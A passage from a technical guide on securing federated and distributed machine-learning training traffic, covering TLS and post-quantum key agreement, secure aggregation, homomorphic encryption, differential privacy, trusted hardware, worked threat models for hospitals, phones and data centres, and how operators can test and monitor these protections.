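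Cloudflare, which carries a large share of web traffic, reported in October 2025 that most of the traffic it handles from human users used the combined method, in large part because browsers update themselves. Training software uses whichever cryptographic library came with it. OpenSSL, one of the most common, has offered the combined method by default since version 3.5 in April 2025. If either end has an older library, the connection usually falls back to the old method without a warning, so operators should check which method their connections actually use.

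Links between data centres can use the same approach. Cano Aguilera and colleagues combined post-quantum and classical cryptography with quantum key distribution, which sends key material as single photons or similarly delicate signals. Quantum key distribution needs special equipment on the link, while post-quantum key agreement usually needs only new software.

Certificates also rely on signatures that a quantum computer could forge, but replacing them is less urgent because a forged signature lets an attacker impersonate a server in a new connection, not decrypt old recordings. The replacements are also newer and less tested. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude*, published by Anthropic in July 2026, describes how its model Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, found an attack that effectively halves the key strength of HAWK, a candidate for a US post-quantum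 signature standard. HAWK had survived two years of expert review. The work took 60 hours and about $100,000 of computing, and PostQuantum.com reported that HAWK's designers withdrew it the next day.

Nobody had deployed HAWK, so no training system was exposed. But a company that had built it permanently into thousands of robots would have had to replace the hardware or accept the weakness. Designers should therefore be able to change signature and key agreement methods through a software update, and the update itself shouldn't depend on a single method.

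### Secrecy from the radio signal itself

On a radio link, the sender can sometimes keep a message secret without any key, as long as the intended receiver gets a better signal than the listener. Aaron Wyner laid the foundations for this in *The Wire-Tap Channel* in 1975. The secrecy capacity is the highest rate at which the sender can transmit reliably while the listener learns practically nothing. For a simple radio channel with random background noise, it is

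$$C_s = \max\big(0,\; B\log_2(1+S_r) - B\log_2(1+S_l)\big)$$

where $B$ is the bandwidth, and $S_r$ and $S_l$ are the ratios of signal to noise at the receiver and the listener.

Suppose a phone uploads an update over a 20 MHz channel, and the signal is 15 times as strong as the noise at the access point but only 3 times as strong at a listener in the street. The access point's capacity is $20 \times \log_2 16 = 80$ Mbit/s, and the listener's is $20 \times \log_2 4 = 40$ Mbit/s. The phone can therefore send 40 Mbit/s in secret. It fills the other 40 Mbit/s with random bits, mixed in so that they take up the listener's entire capacity. A 14 MB update takes 2.8 seconds this way instead of 1.4.

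The calculation depends on knowing how well the listener can hear. With a better antenna, the listener's ratio might rise from 3 to 7 and its capacity to 60 Mbit/s. The true secrecy capacity would then be only 20 Mbit/s, and a phone that still sent 40 Mbit/s could leak up to half of the update. If the listener's signal were as good as the access point's, the secrecy capacity would be zero. Passive listeners don't transmit, so the phone can't measure their channel or even detect them.

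A factory might use the distance to its fence to estimate the strongest signal a listener could receive, but a drone or a device hidden inside the fence would make that estimate wrong. Encryption works even if the listener receives a perfect copy of the signal, and it can continue past the access point, where physical-layer secrecy ends. Physical-layer secrecy is therefore best used in addition to encryption.

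### How encrypted links fail

TLS prevents a passive listener from reading messages if both ends use sound algorithms and keep their keys secret, but the metadata stay visible. Surveys of federated learning sometimes state that TLS effectively defeats passive interception, which is true only of message contents. TLS also protects data only on the connections that use it, and only until the data are decrypted at the end of the TLS connection. Most practical failures happen where TLS doesn't protect the data or come from a setting that weakens its checks.

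**Unchecked certificates.** A2A requires encryption in production, but its guidance is only that clients "should" check the server's certificate, a word that allows exceptions in technical standards. A client that skips the check is still safe from a passive eavesdropper, so a test that only looks for readable traffic won't find the problem. But an active interceptor can pose as the server and collect the agent's messages and the credentials sent with them.

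**Encryption that ends at a proxy.** Companies often put a proxy in front of a server to handle encryption, and the proxy forwards the decrypted messages to the server. NVIDIA FLARE supports this arrangement and leaves it to the operator to protect the connection behind the proxy. If that connection is unprotected, a listener there can read every client's updates. FLARE puts a token in each message that identifies the client, so the listener might also be able to copy the token and impersonate the client.

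One remedy is to encrypt the messages themselves, so that only the final recipient can read them. AGNTCY's *A2A over SLIM* describes an experimental version of A2A that does this, whereas the standard versions protect only the individual connections. The proxies can still forward the encrypted messages but can't inspect them, which is a drawback for companies that want their proxies to inspect traffic.

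**Shared keys.** Open Federated Learning has a test mode in which all clients use the same certificate, so any client can impersonate any other approved client. Flower warns against using one private key for several services, because a break-in at the least protected service would expose the identity of all of them. Similarly, on a Wi-Fi network that uses the older WPA2 standard with a shared password, anyone who knows the password and records a device joining can decrypt that device's Wi-Fi traffic, though TLS inside the Wi-Fi connection would still protect the updates.

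The authority that signs the certificates is an even more valuable target, because whoever steals its private key can issue a certificate in any participant's name. Open Federated Learning's scripts create one such authority for each project.

**Unprotected secondary ports.** A program may protect its main connection but leave another one open. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-567* (2026), an entry in a public database of software flaws, describes a vLLM service that passes cached results between machines. Operators gave the service a private network address, but the PyTorch function it used listened on every network the machine was connected to. An attacker who could reach the port could take over the server. The flaw affected only one configuration, in versions 0.6.5 to 0.8.4. vLLM now forces the service to use the private address.

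OSV rates this flaw 9.8 out of 10, while Red Hat's *RHSB-2025-001 vLLM Distributed KV cache features* (2025) rates its impact as moderate because Red Hat's products isolate the machines by default. Much of the danger therefore depended on whether a firewall isolated the machines, and an operator who relied on the address setting alone would have been exposed without knowing it.

Another flaw let outsiders receive internal traffic without tapping a cable. According to OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2016* (2026), the main machine in a vLLM cluster sent its broadcasts to anyone who connected to a certain port. These broadcasts described the data that the machines exchanged but didn't include the values, and OSV considers them useless to an attacker. A similar port carrying gradients or weights would have exposed the training data or the model. Encryption alone wouldn't have helped, because the machine would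 have agreed on a key with anyone who connected.

vLLM can require a key for access, but only at web addresses that start with `/v1`. Another address on the same port, `/invocations`, runs the same model without the key, so the vLLM project recommends a proxy that blocks every address the operator hasn't explicitly allowed.

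## Secure aggregation, encrypted computation and added noise

Even with TLS on every link, an outsider who has broken into the server or a proxy in front of it can read every client's update. An outsider can also get the global model by enrolling a device or downloading the finished product. Several methods limit what such outsiders can learn. Researchers designed most of them to protect against a curious server, but the guarantees also hold against an intruder who only watches the server, because that intruder sees the same data.

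### Adding numbers without seeing them

Secure aggregation gives the server the sum of the clients' updates but none of the individual ones. Most current systems are based on a protocol that Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues designed at Google for phones (*Practical Secure Aggregation for Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning*, 2017).

Suppose clients A, B and C hold the values 5, 3 and 7. Each pair agrees on a random number, called a mask, which one of them adds and the other subtracts.

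| Client | Value | A–B mask (10) | A–C mask (−4) | B–C mask (6) | Message |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | +10 | −4 | | 11 |
| B | 3 | −10 | | +6 | −1 |
| C | 7 | | +4 | −6 | 5 |
| Sum | 15 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 15 |

With ordinary numbers, a listener could still guess that an unusually large message hides a large value. Real systems avoid this by using only remainders after division by a fixed number. If that number is 100, the clients send 11, 99 and 5. These add up to 115, which has a remainder of 15. When each mask is equally likely to be any whole number from 0 to 99, so is each message, whatever value it hides.

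An update has millions of values, so sending a mask for each one would multiply the traffic. Instead, each pair of clients agrees on a short secret, using the same kind of key agreement as TLS, and both clients expand it into millions of random-looking numbers to use as masks. The server passes along the public values for the key agreement because phones usually can't contact each other directly.

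An eavesdropper who reads every client's link sees only what the server sees, and Bonawitz and colleagues proved that a passive server learns nothing beyond the sum of the clients' updates. The masks therefore protect individual updates even where TLS is missing or ends too early. *Communication-Computation Efficient Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning* (2020) tested an attacker who captures one client's message and guesses which pictures the client trained on. Without masks, roughly 60 to 70% of the pictures the attacker picked out were training data. With masks, the figure was about 50%, no better than chance.

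### When a client drops out

If C drops out after agreeing on its masks, the server receives 11 and −1, which add up to 10 instead of 8. The extra 2 comes from C's masks, −4 and 6, which no longer cancel. The server could request these masks from A and B, but they might drop out too.

Each client therefore splits its secret key into shares at the start and gives one to every other client, so that any $t$ of them can rebuild the key. For example, to let any two clients rebuild the number 7, C can draw a line that has height 7 at position 0 and a random slope, say 3. The shares are the line's heights at positions 1, 2 and 3, which are 10, 13 and 16. Any two of these points determine the line, and so its height at position 0. A single point doesn't reveal that height, because lines through the point can have any height at position 0. For a larger $t$, C uses a curve instead of a line.

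This creates a new problem if C was only slow. Once the server has rebuilt C's masks, it can strip them from C's late message: 5 − 4 + 6 = 7. Bonawitz and colleagues prevent this with an extra private mask for each client, so that client $u$ sends

$$y_u = x_u + G(b_u) + \sum_{v>u} G(s_{uv}) - \sum_{v<u} G(s_{uv}) \pmod R$$

where $x_u$ is the update, $b_u$ the seed of the private mask, $s_{uv}$ the secret that $u$ shares with $v$, $G$ the function that expands a seed into a mask, and $R$ the number by which everyone divides. Clients also hold shares of each other's private seeds. They help the server rebuild a client's private mask if its message arrived, or its key if it didn't, but never both.

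A malicious server could still tell some clients that C had dropped out and others that it hadn't, and collect both kinds of share. It could also pretend to be all the other clients and so know every mask. An active interceptor could attempt the same attacks on links that don't authenticate the server. In the stronger version of the protocol, clients register signing keys in advance, sign their messages to each other, and confirm that they all received the same list of remaining clients. The threshold $t$ must also exceed half the clients. This stronger version is necessary when an outsider has taken control of the server and isn't just watching it.

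### What secure aggregation costs

With 1,024 clients and about a million 16-bit values each, the 2017 protocol multiplied a client's traffic by 1.73. Most of this increase is unavoidable, because the sum of 1,024 such values needs 26 bits and every masked value has to be that long. Dropouts add a much larger overhead on the server. In a test with 1,000 clients and 100,000 values, the server needed about 5 seconds when no client dropped out and almost 7 minutes when 30% did, because it had to regenerate the masks that each missing client shared with each remaining one.

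Later protocols reduce this work. In SecAgg+, each client shares masks with only a few others. In OPA, each client sends a single message per round, and a small committee of clients helps the server remove the combined mask. *DisAgg* (Mehmood, Tatsis and colleagues, 2026) uses no masks. Each client splits its update into shares, encrypts each share for one committee member, and sends them through the server. The members add up the shares they receive and return only the totals, from which the server reconstructs the sum of the updates.

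For 100,000 clients and 100,000 values, DisAgg was 4.6 times as fast as OPA. Mehmood and colleagues measured the computing time on one machine and estimated the transfer times from typical 5G speeds. DisAgg's speed requires larger downloads by the committee. With a million clients and a million values, each member would download about 12 GB per round in the fastest setting, compared with 32 MB in OPA. The researchers calculate that a larger committee would cut this to 269 MB and that DisAgg would still be three times as fast as OPA. The download grows in proportion to the model, and ResNet-18 has more than ten million values.

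DisAgg also assumes that the server picks the committee honestly. An outsider who controls the server and has enrolled enough devices could appoint them all to the committee and reconstruct every update. Mehmood and colleagues suggest choosing the committee with a public source of randomness that the server can't influence.

Secure aggregation adds much less overhead for a group of hospitals, because there are few clients and they rarely drop out. *Secure Aggregation for Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning on Clinical EEG Data* (2026) simulated 10 to 70 clients over 100 rounds, and training still worked. Variants that resist malicious parties or let clients verify the sum needed more computing and traffic. For larger systems, *Fundamental Limits of Information-Theoretic Secure Aggregation with User Dropouts in Federated Learning* (2026) derives lower bounds on the communication required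 and describes a scheme that adapts to actual dropouts, whereas earlier designs of this type plan for the worst case.

The masks also prevent the server from using defences against poisoned updates such as Krum and trimmed mean, which compare individual updates that the server can no longer see. *Armadillo* (2025) has clients attach a cryptographic proof that their hidden update is valid, for instance that it stays within a size limit. Checking the proofs took the server about 15 seconds for 1,000 clients, each with an update of about 16,000 values. A size limit wouldn't stop poisoned updates that imitate honest ones.

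### What the sum gives away

An outsider can learn the sum without breaking secure aggregation. As *Achieving Security and Privacy in Federated Learning Systems* (2020) points out, the difference between two successive global models is the combined update. If the server averages three clients' values and the model moves by 5, the sum was 15. Anyone who reads both broadcasts, including an enrolled device, can do this subtraction. If that device contributed 3, its owner knows that the other two values add up to 12.

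Adding many clients' updates together hides each one poorly if the updates have many parameters. Suppose an attacker knows that a client sent one of two possible updates, which differ by 1 in every parameter. A hundred other clients each add random variation with a standard deviation of 1, so their sum has a standard deviation of about 10. With one parameter, the attacker's best possible guess is right 52% of the time. Each further parameter adds a little evidence, so if the variations are independent across parameters, the guess is right 84% of the time with 400 parameters and almost always with 10,000.

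*Secure Aggregation is Not Private Against Membership Inference Attacks* (Ngo, Östman and colleagues, 2024) analyses this effect for realistic updates, whose values are correlated. On census records and handwritten digits, an attacker who saw a single round could keep both false alarms and misses low. However, the attacker had to choose between only two candidate updates, and the researchers picked the pair that was easiest to tell apart. The result shows that summing updates gives no general guarantee of privacy, but a real attacker rarely has only two candidates to consider.

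Over many rounds, an attacker can work out individual clients' contributions by comparing the totals from different groups of clients. For example, a score might measure how strongly an update reacts to a certain patient's record, and the scores might add up when the updates do. If A and B together score 9, B and C score 3, and A and C score 8, then A must score 7, B 2 and C 1, so A probably has the record.

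*Client-specific Property Inference against Secure Aggregation in Federated Learning* (Kerkouche, Ács and Fritz, 2023) describes such an attack on image classifiers. The attack trains a simple model on similar data to compute the score, then solves for each client's contribution. In the tests, 5 of 50 clients held a target picture, and 10 clients took part in each round. The F1 score for finding those five clients peaked at 0.86 in one setting and 0.79 in another, and took about 100 rounds to settle. The attack did worse with more clients or more data per client. The same method also identified clients that sent poisoned updates, so it can help a defender.

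Their attacker is the server or a client. An outsider could combine metadata with the models an enrolled device receives, as in the attack on a chosen class, but would have fewer and less precise equations because one device doesn't receive the model every round.

The shared model can reveal whose data it was trained on, even without a list of participants. In *Membership Inference Attacks on Deep Regression Models for Neuroimaging* (2021), eight institutions trained a model on brain scans, and one of them used the shared model to guess which scans the others had used. It was right about 60% of the time on average, and up to 80% for some pairs of institutions with very different data. Secure aggregation does not protect against this attack, because it hides the messages used to compute the shared model but not the model itself. *Privacy-preserving federated tensor decomposition of single-cell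 immune data* (2026) notes the same limitation in its own use of secure aggregation.

Secure aggregation also protects rare features poorly. If only one client typed a certain name, that client alone determines the matching entries in the sum. *Per-element Secure Aggregation against Data Reconstruction Attacks in Federated Learning* (2025) proposes revealing an entry only if at least a set number of clients contributed a nonzero value. This suits word counts better than dense networks, where almost every client changes almost every entry.

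Someone who can alter the downlink can make the sum reveal a single client's contribution. The attacker sends everyone except the target a model that produces no useful gradient. If B and C then contribute 0, the sum is A's 5. Pasquini, Francati and Ateniese showed in *Eluding Secure Aggregation in Federated Learning via Model Inconsistency* (2021) that a malicious server can do this with any number of clients and any secure aggregation protocol. An interceptor would have to alter the model on every link except the target's, which is realistic only close to the server. Clients can defend themselves by comparing fingerprints of the models they received before they send anything.

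### Adding encrypted numbers

Additively homomorphic encryption lets a server add numbers that it can't read. In the Paillier scheme, the public key is a product of two secret primes, $n = pq$, and a client encrypts the number $m$ as

$$E(m) = (1+n)^m\, r^n \bmod n^2$$

where $r$ is random. Multiplying two encrypted numbers gives an encryption of their sum. With the toy key $n = 35$, the clients' values 5, 3 and 7 might become 718, 642 and 79. The server multiplies these and keeps the remainder after division by 1,225, which is 1,174. Whoever knows the primes 5 and 7 can decrypt this to 15. Real keys are hundreds of digits long.

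How well encrypted computation protects against an outsider depends on who holds the decryption key. In the simplest design, all clients share the key and the server doesn't have it, so an outsider who breaks into the server finds only encrypted updates. But in a system anyone can join, the outsider can enrol a device, receive the key, and decrypt the uplink traffic captured from every other client. A safer design splits the key among the clients so that a minimum number must cooperate to decrypt, and they decrypt only the sum. Alternatively, a separate organization can hold the key, as long as the same break-in wouldn't reach both it and the server.

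Unlike secure aggregation, homomorphic encryption can also hide the global model from the server. The server returns the encrypted sum, and the clients decrypt it and update their own copies of the model. A listener without the key then can't read the downlink either.

Homomorphic encryption makes messages much larger. With a 2,048-bit key, a Paillier ciphertext takes 512 bytes, 128 times the size of a four-byte value, although a client can pack several values into one ciphertext. Newer systems often use CKKS, which encrypts thousands of values together. With typical settings for adding, a ciphertext of about 246 KB holds 4,096 values, or 60 bytes per value. That is 15 times the usual size and would turn ResNet-18's 47 MB update into about 700 MB. Sending it at 100 Mbit/s would take almost a minute instead of 4 seconds. CKKS is slightly inexact, but the errors stay very small when the server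 only adds. *One-Shot Secure Aggregation* (2025), a design for small connected devices, combines CKKS with masked shares so that each client sends one message per round. The server's work still grows in proportion to both the number of clients and the size of the model.

Some systems save traffic by encrypting only the most sensitive part of an update. Encrypting a tenth of the values with the CKKS settings above would increase the update's size by a factor of 2.4 instead of 15. However, the unencrypted part can still reveal training data. DAGER recovered short texts just as well after researchers had randomly deleted 99% of the gradient, so encrypting a random 99% wouldn't have stopped it. Encrypting the layers that DAGER uses would stop it, but TIGER draws on 15 layers. For text, the protection that partial encryption gives therefore depends on which attack the listener uses.

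Homomorphic encryption doesn't protect against altered messages. An interceptor can encrypt 7 with the public key and multiply B's message, 642, by the result, 79. The server then receives 493, which decrypts to 10 instead of 3. Masked updates have the same weakness, since adding 4 to A's message of 11 raises the sum from 15 to 19. The interceptor can't read either update but can shift it by any chosen amount, which is enough for many poisoning attacks. Both methods therefore also need authenticated links.

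### Limiting what an output can reveal

Differential privacy also covers information that the system publishes on purpose. A randomized training method $M$ satisfies it if, for any two data sets $D$ and $D'$ that differ in one record, and any set of possible outputs $E$,

$$P(M(D) \in E) \le e^{\varepsilon}\, P(M(D') \in E) + \delta$$

A smaller $\varepsilon$ means stronger privacy, and $\delta$ is a small allowance for exceptions. Ignoring $\delta$, an attacker who starts out 50% sure that a record was used can become at most 73% sure at $\varepsilon = 1$. At $\varepsilon = 8$, the limit is 99.97%, so the formal guarantee is very weak.

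The usual training method has two steps. It first clips each example's gradient $g_i$ to a maximum length $C$, then adds random noise in proportion to $C$:

$$\bar g_i = \frac{g_i}{\max(1, \|g_i\|/C)}, \qquad \tilde g = \frac{1}{L}\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{L} \bar g_i + \mathcal N(0, \sigma^2 C^2 I)\Big)$$

Here $L$ is the batch size and $\sigma$ sets the amount of noise. A gradient of (3, 4) has length 5, and clipping it to length 1 gives (0.6, 0.8). Without clipping, one unusual example could have an effect too large for the noise to hide. Each training step reveals a little more, so software adds up the privacy loss over the whole run.

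A stated $\varepsilon$ means little unless the reader knows whether it covers one training step or the whole run, and whether it covers one record or everything a client holds. For example, if a phone's owner has typed thousands of sentences, a guarantee for each sentence separately could still let a listener learn what the owner usually writes about.

### Who adds the noise

If each client adds noise before sending its update, a listener on the uplink captures only the noisy version. If the server adds the noise after averaging, anyone who reads an update on the uplink or on the server gets the exact values, so the noise protects only against people who see just the broadcast or the finished model.

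Noise distorts the average much more when each client adds it than when the server does. Suppose 100 clients send updates clipped to a length of at most 1, and noise with a standard deviation of 1 in each parameter is enough to hide one update. If the server adds this noise once to the sum, the noise in the average has a standard deviation of 0.01. If each client adds it independently, the standard deviation is 0.1, ten times as large.

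Secure aggregation allows a compromise in which each client adds noise of only 0.1. This is too little to hide the client's update, so the masks provide the rest of the protection. The noise in the sum grows to 1, as if the server had added it. The server never sees an unmasked update, and the published model has the full privacy guarantee. But if an attacker removes a client's masks, only the weak noise protects its update. Designers should also add some extra noise to make up for clients that drop out.

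None of these versions stops a listener from copying the model, because the noisy model is the one that the owner uses.

### What noise costs and what it stops

Fernandez-de-Retana, Zulaika and colleagues (2025), in *Differential Privacy*, measured the effect on classifiers that decide whether a photograph shows a hot dog. The table gives their accuracy in percent, where guessing would score 50.

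| Model | No noise | ε = 50 | ε = 25 | ε = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small network, trained from scratch | 58.4 | 58.8 | 59.8 | 56.2 |
| ResNet50, only the last layer trained | 88.6 | 86.6 | 86.8 | 84.4 |
| DINOv2, only the last layer trained | 97.2 | 96.8 | 96.8 | 96.4 |

DINOv2 lost less than one percentage point at $\varepsilon = 8$. It had already learned to recognize objects in earlier training, so it had little left to learn during the noisy training.

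They then tried to reconstruct handwritten digits from an intercepted gradient. Without noise the digit was recognizable, but at $\varepsilon = 8$ the attack produced only static. This is much better protection than the formula guarantees, because even a small error in the gradient can make gradient matching fail. The test used a different model and task from the accuracy test, and a single centrally trained network rather than a federation, so the two tests don't show that any one system was both accurate and protected.

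The study also tested a variant that replaces the random noise with a penalty term in the loss. All three models were more accurate with this variant than with ordinary training, but the attacker reconstructed the digit as well as it did with no protection. Fernandez-de-Retana and colleagues write that the variant formally satisfies differential privacy, which is hard to accept because a penalty term adds no randomness to the gradient the client sends.

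Other studies found much larger losses of accuracy when each client adds its own noise. *Local Differential Privacy is Not Enough* (You, Dong and colleagues, 2025) cites one in which accuracy fell by up to 24% at $\varepsilon = 10$ and 52% at $\varepsilon = 1$. It also shows that noise at $\varepsilon = 10$ doesn't stop an attacker who can alter the model. In the paper's attack, a malicious server adds layers that concentrate information about a chosen victim's pictures in a few gradient values, so that clipping removes less of it. The server also adds parts whose true gradient is zero, which lets it measure the noise and filter some of it out. It recovered the main subjects of pictures from batches of 16. An interceptor could try this on a client that accepts altered models, so client noise doesn't make up for a missing integrity check.

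### Trusted hardware

Confidential computing runs a program in a trusted execution environment, a part of the processor that keeps the program's memory encrypted and closed to the rest of the machine, including the operating system. If the aggregation program runs inside one, an outsider who breaks into the server's ordinary software still can't read the updates. Clients need proof that they are sending their data to such a program, which they get through remote attestation:

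1. The processor computes a fingerprint of the program it has loaded.
2. It signs the fingerprint, together with a public key that the program has just created. The signing key traces back to the chip's manufacturer.
3. The client checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with that of the program it expects.
4. The client encrypts its update so that only the holder of the matching private key, which never leaves the protected memory, can read it.

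The signed statement has to include the public key. Otherwise an interceptor could pass on a genuine attestation and substitute its own key. Attestation also prevents a proxy from reading the updates it forwards.

Unlike secure aggregation, this method lets the server's program inspect individual updates, so it can run Krum or any other filter against poisoning. It also avoids the large messages of homomorphic encryption. But everyone has to trust the chip's manufacturer and the program. Attestation can verify which program is running, but not that the program is free of security flaws.

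The protected memory can also leak through side channels, which are physical or timing effects that depend on the secret data. Suppose a client sends only the non-zero entries from a tally of the words its user typed. The program adds each entry to the matching location in memory, and the operating system may be able to observe which locations it accesses. An intruder could then learn which words the user typed without decrypting anything. The program can prevent this by accessing every location in the same order for every client, but that takes more time.

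Other attacks target the chip. In 2018, the Foreshadow attack read the protected memory of Intel's SGX, including the keys used for attestation, by exploiting the way processors calculate ahead. With such a key, an attacker can make an ordinary program look like a protected one. Intel issued fixes, but in October 2025 researchers used an attack called TEE.fail to recover attestation keys from newer Intel processors, with inexpensive equipment attached to the server's memory. The attack requires physical access, so a dishonest technician in the data centre could carry it out, but someone who only listens on a distant cable could not. Chip makers generally exclude physical attacks from their security guarantees.

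### What each method leaves exposed

The listener in this table is an outsider who reads every link and may have enrolled a device. The table shows each method on its own, except trusted hardware, which includes the encrypted connection that attestation sets up.

| Method | Uplink content | Broadcast model | Aggregate | Metadata | Altered messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TLS | Hidden until the server or proxy decrypts it | Hidden on the link, but enrolled devices receive it | Exposed to anyone with two successive models | Visible | Detected |
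| Secure aggregation | Individual updates hidden, even on the server | Exposed | Exposed | Visible | Not detected without signatures or TLS |
| Homomorphic encryption | Hidden from anyone without the key | Hidden if the server sends it encrypted, but enrolled devices can read it | Hidden from anyone without the key | Visible, with larger messages | Not detected, and easy to shift by a chosen amount |
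| Noise from each client | Noisy | Exposed, but reveals less about the data | Noisy | Visible | Not detected |
| Noise from the server | Exposed | Exposed, but reveals less about the data | Exact, because the listener can add up the uplinks | Visible | Not detected |
| Trusted hardware | Hidden, apart from side channels | Hidden on the link, but enrolled devices receive it | Exposed to anyone with two successive models | Visible | Detected |

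## Choosing and testing protections for a given system

No protection covers every threat, so an operator has to work out which ones a particular system needs. This takes six steps:

1. List every link that carries training traffic, including links behind a proxy, to backup storage and between processes on different machines. Note where encryption starts and ends.
2. For each link, write down what a listener would gain if the traffic were readable, and what encryption would still leave visible.
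3. Rank the harms by how serious they are and how little an attacker needs. An attack that a listener can finish alone ranks above an equally serious one that also needs an enrolled device and the power to drop traffic.
4. Choose protections for the worst harms first. Add another only if it prevents something that the earlier ones don't.
5. Test the protections on the running system.
6. Decide what to watch in operation and who will respond to a warning.

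The three systems below are invented examples.

### Five hospitals training over the internet

Five hospitals fine-tune a language model on doctors' notes, and all five take part in every round. The first two steps might give this table:

| Link | If readable | If encrypted |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital to proxy | One hospital's updates and the current model | Size and timing |
| Proxy to server | Every hospital's updates | Size and timing |
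| Server to backup storage | Every saved model | When the server saves a model |

The listener is probably someone who has broken into the proxy or a router on the path. The worst targeted attack is reconstructing a chosen patient's notes, since such attacks work well on text and need only captured messages.

The hospitals should use TLS 1.3 with certificates at both ends, and encrypt the link behind the proxy too. They also need post-quantum key agreement, because the notes will stay sensitive for decades. Secure aggregation would keep an intruder on the server or proxy from reading individual updates, and adds little overhead in a group this small. A little noise added by each hospital would limit what can be learned from the finished model. The privacy guarantee should cover all of a patient's notes together, not each note separately.

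Padding and dummy participation would achieve little, because everyone uploads in every round and the project is probably public. Homomorphic encryption would make messages many times larger, and its main benefit would be to hide the model from a server that the hospitals trust with it. Secure aggregation hides poisoned updates from the server, so if the hospitals worry more about those, they could run the aggregation program on trusted hardware instead.

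### Phones training over 5G

A keyboard app trains its model on a million phones, 1,000 per round. The likely listener is someone nearby with a radio receiver, who can see when a phone uploads but not what it sends. A mobile operator, or a government that controls one, can observe many more phones and drop their traffic. Either could use this access to make the keyboard fail for speakers of a minority language.

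At this scale, an enrolled phone rarely receives the model, so ranking individual clients would work poorly. But if the speakers live in one region, the operator can drop that region's uploads without identifying anyone.

Each phone should check the server's certificate and add a little noise to its update, and the system should use secure aggregation to combine the updates. Encryption can't stop a network operator from dropping traffic, so a phone whose upload fails should be able to join a later round over Wi-Fi, preferably through another company's network. The server should measure accuracy separately for each language.

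Client certificates would add little because anyone can install the app. Anyone with the app can also learn the model's size, so padding would hide nothing secret. Having every phone upload in every round would hide who takes part, but is impractical at this scale. The radio listener can therefore still tell when a phone is training, which seems an acceptable risk for a keyboard but might not be for an app used only by patients with one disease.

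### One training run across two data centres

Suppose a company trains a model in two data centres joined by leased fibre. A listener would most likely tap the fibre or compromise a switch, perhaps for a competitor or a foreign intelligence service. The worst targeted attack would be to record one complete transfer of the parameters when training is almost finished.

An IPsec tunnel between the training machines protects the traffic from the tap and the switch, and rejects altered packets. The tunnel should use post-quantum key agreement, and a firewall should block all other traffic between the sites. MACsec on the fibre can provide a second layer of protection.

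Secure aggregation is pointless here because one company owns both sites. Adding noise would make the model worse without stopping anyone from copying it. Encrypting traffic between the GPUs inside each server would slow training, and it protects against someone with access to the servers, not someone with access to the cable. If the progress of the run is secret, the company can send filler traffic to keep the link equally busy throughout, which is practical if the link has spare capacity.

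### Testing the protections

**The operator records the traffic** on every port of each link while the system starts up, enrols a client, completes a round, saves a model and recovers from a crash. No readable payload should appear. To check this, the operator should send a test update that contains a known pattern, with compression turned off, and search the recording for the pattern. The operator should first run this test with encryption off, to confirm that the search can find the pattern. Searching for readable words isn't enough, because unencrypted gradients also look like random bytes. Any connection that isn't on the list from step 1 needs an explanation.

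The operator can test whether the software rejects wrong certificates by presenting an expired certificate, one from an unknown authority, and a valid one issued for a different name. The last catches software that checks the signature but not the name. Each connection should fail before either side sends a model or a password, and the software shouldn't retry without encryption. If both ends have to prove their identity, the operator should run the test in both directions.

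**The operator can try to reconstruct its own data** from unencrypted updates, which shows what an intruder on the server could learn. The test should use the real model, batch size and training settings. For images, the feasibility probe gives a first indication in about 4,000 passes through the model, whereas Valadi and colleagues needed about 10,000 iterations for one full attack and 100,000 when they also tuned its settings. They have published their attack code in a tool called LeakPro. For text, instead of gradient matching, the operator should use an attack that tests vocabulary tokens.

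A badly run attack can make a system look safe. When Valadi and colleagues attacked YOLOv8-nano with fixed statistics, the gradient-matching score varied by only about one part in ten billion. The attack returned a uniform image with ordinary 32-bit numbers but recovered faint structure with 64-bit numbers. An operator should therefore first try the attack on a model known to leak, then on many of the system's own records, especially unusual ones. For tables of patient data, the operator should compare the result with simple guesses based on typical values, because a reconstruction can get common values right by chance.

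**Finding the holders of a rare class.** The operator applies Severi and colleagues' scoring method to its own participation records, using only the global models that an enrolled device would have received. Suppose 15 of 60 clients hold the class. If 10 of those holders are among the 15 highest-scoring clients, the records reveal many of the holders. Picking 15 clients at random would find seven or more holders only about 3% of the time.

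If all clients take part in every round, as the five hospitals do, they all get the same score and the method reveals nothing. But an interceptor with access to the global model could drop one hospital's upload at a time and see which omission makes the model worse on the class. The attacker may not need to do this if one of the hospitals is well known for treating the disease.

### What to watch in operation

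Passive listening leaves no trace in the traffic, because the recipient gets the same messages whether or not someone copied them. The operator might find signs of the intrusion in a compromised router's logs, but the training system can detect only what the listener does next. A listener who just wants the data or the model may never do anything noticeable, so the operator has to prevent this kind of attack rather than rely on detecting it.

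An attacker who interferes with training may cause updates from certain clients to go missing or accuracy on one class to fall. Ordinary packet loss mostly slows uploads, because TLS normally runs over TCP, which resends lost packets. It causes a whole update to go missing only if the connection breaks or the client misses a deadline.

Suppose 2% of updates normally go missing. If the server picked a client 28 times, it would expect to miss about half an update. The probability of missing five or more by chance is about 1 in 4,700 for a single client, and just over 1% for at least one client in a group of 60. This calculation assumes independent failures, but a faulty router can cause many in a row, so five missing updates are a reason to investigate, not proof of an attack.

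The operator should then check what the affected clients have in common. Suppose five of the 60 clients lose unusually many updates. If losses were random, the chance that all five belong to the 15 that hold a rare class would be about 1 in 1,800. The pattern can still have an innocent cause, for example if speakers of a minority language live where coverage is poor. Comparing the affected clients with others on the same network would help to rule this out.

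| What to check | Ordinary loss | Targeted dropping |
|---|---|---|
| Affected clients | Share a provider, region or type of device | Hold the same class |
| Affected traffic | Downloads and other large transfers too | Mainly model uploads |
| Start | Often follows an outage or network change | May start for several clients at once, after many normal rounds |
| Accuracy | Usually little change | Falls mostly on one class |

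The attacker in Severi and colleagues' work must first observe normal rounds to identify its targets, so losses that start suddenly are suspicious. They also note that dropping too many clients could reveal the attack, so a careful attacker will keep the losses small. An operator can test for selective dropping by having an affected client send a meaningless file of the same size as a model update at another time. If such files regularly arrive but model updates don't, someone may be choosing what to drop. This test can't detect an attacker who blocks everything.

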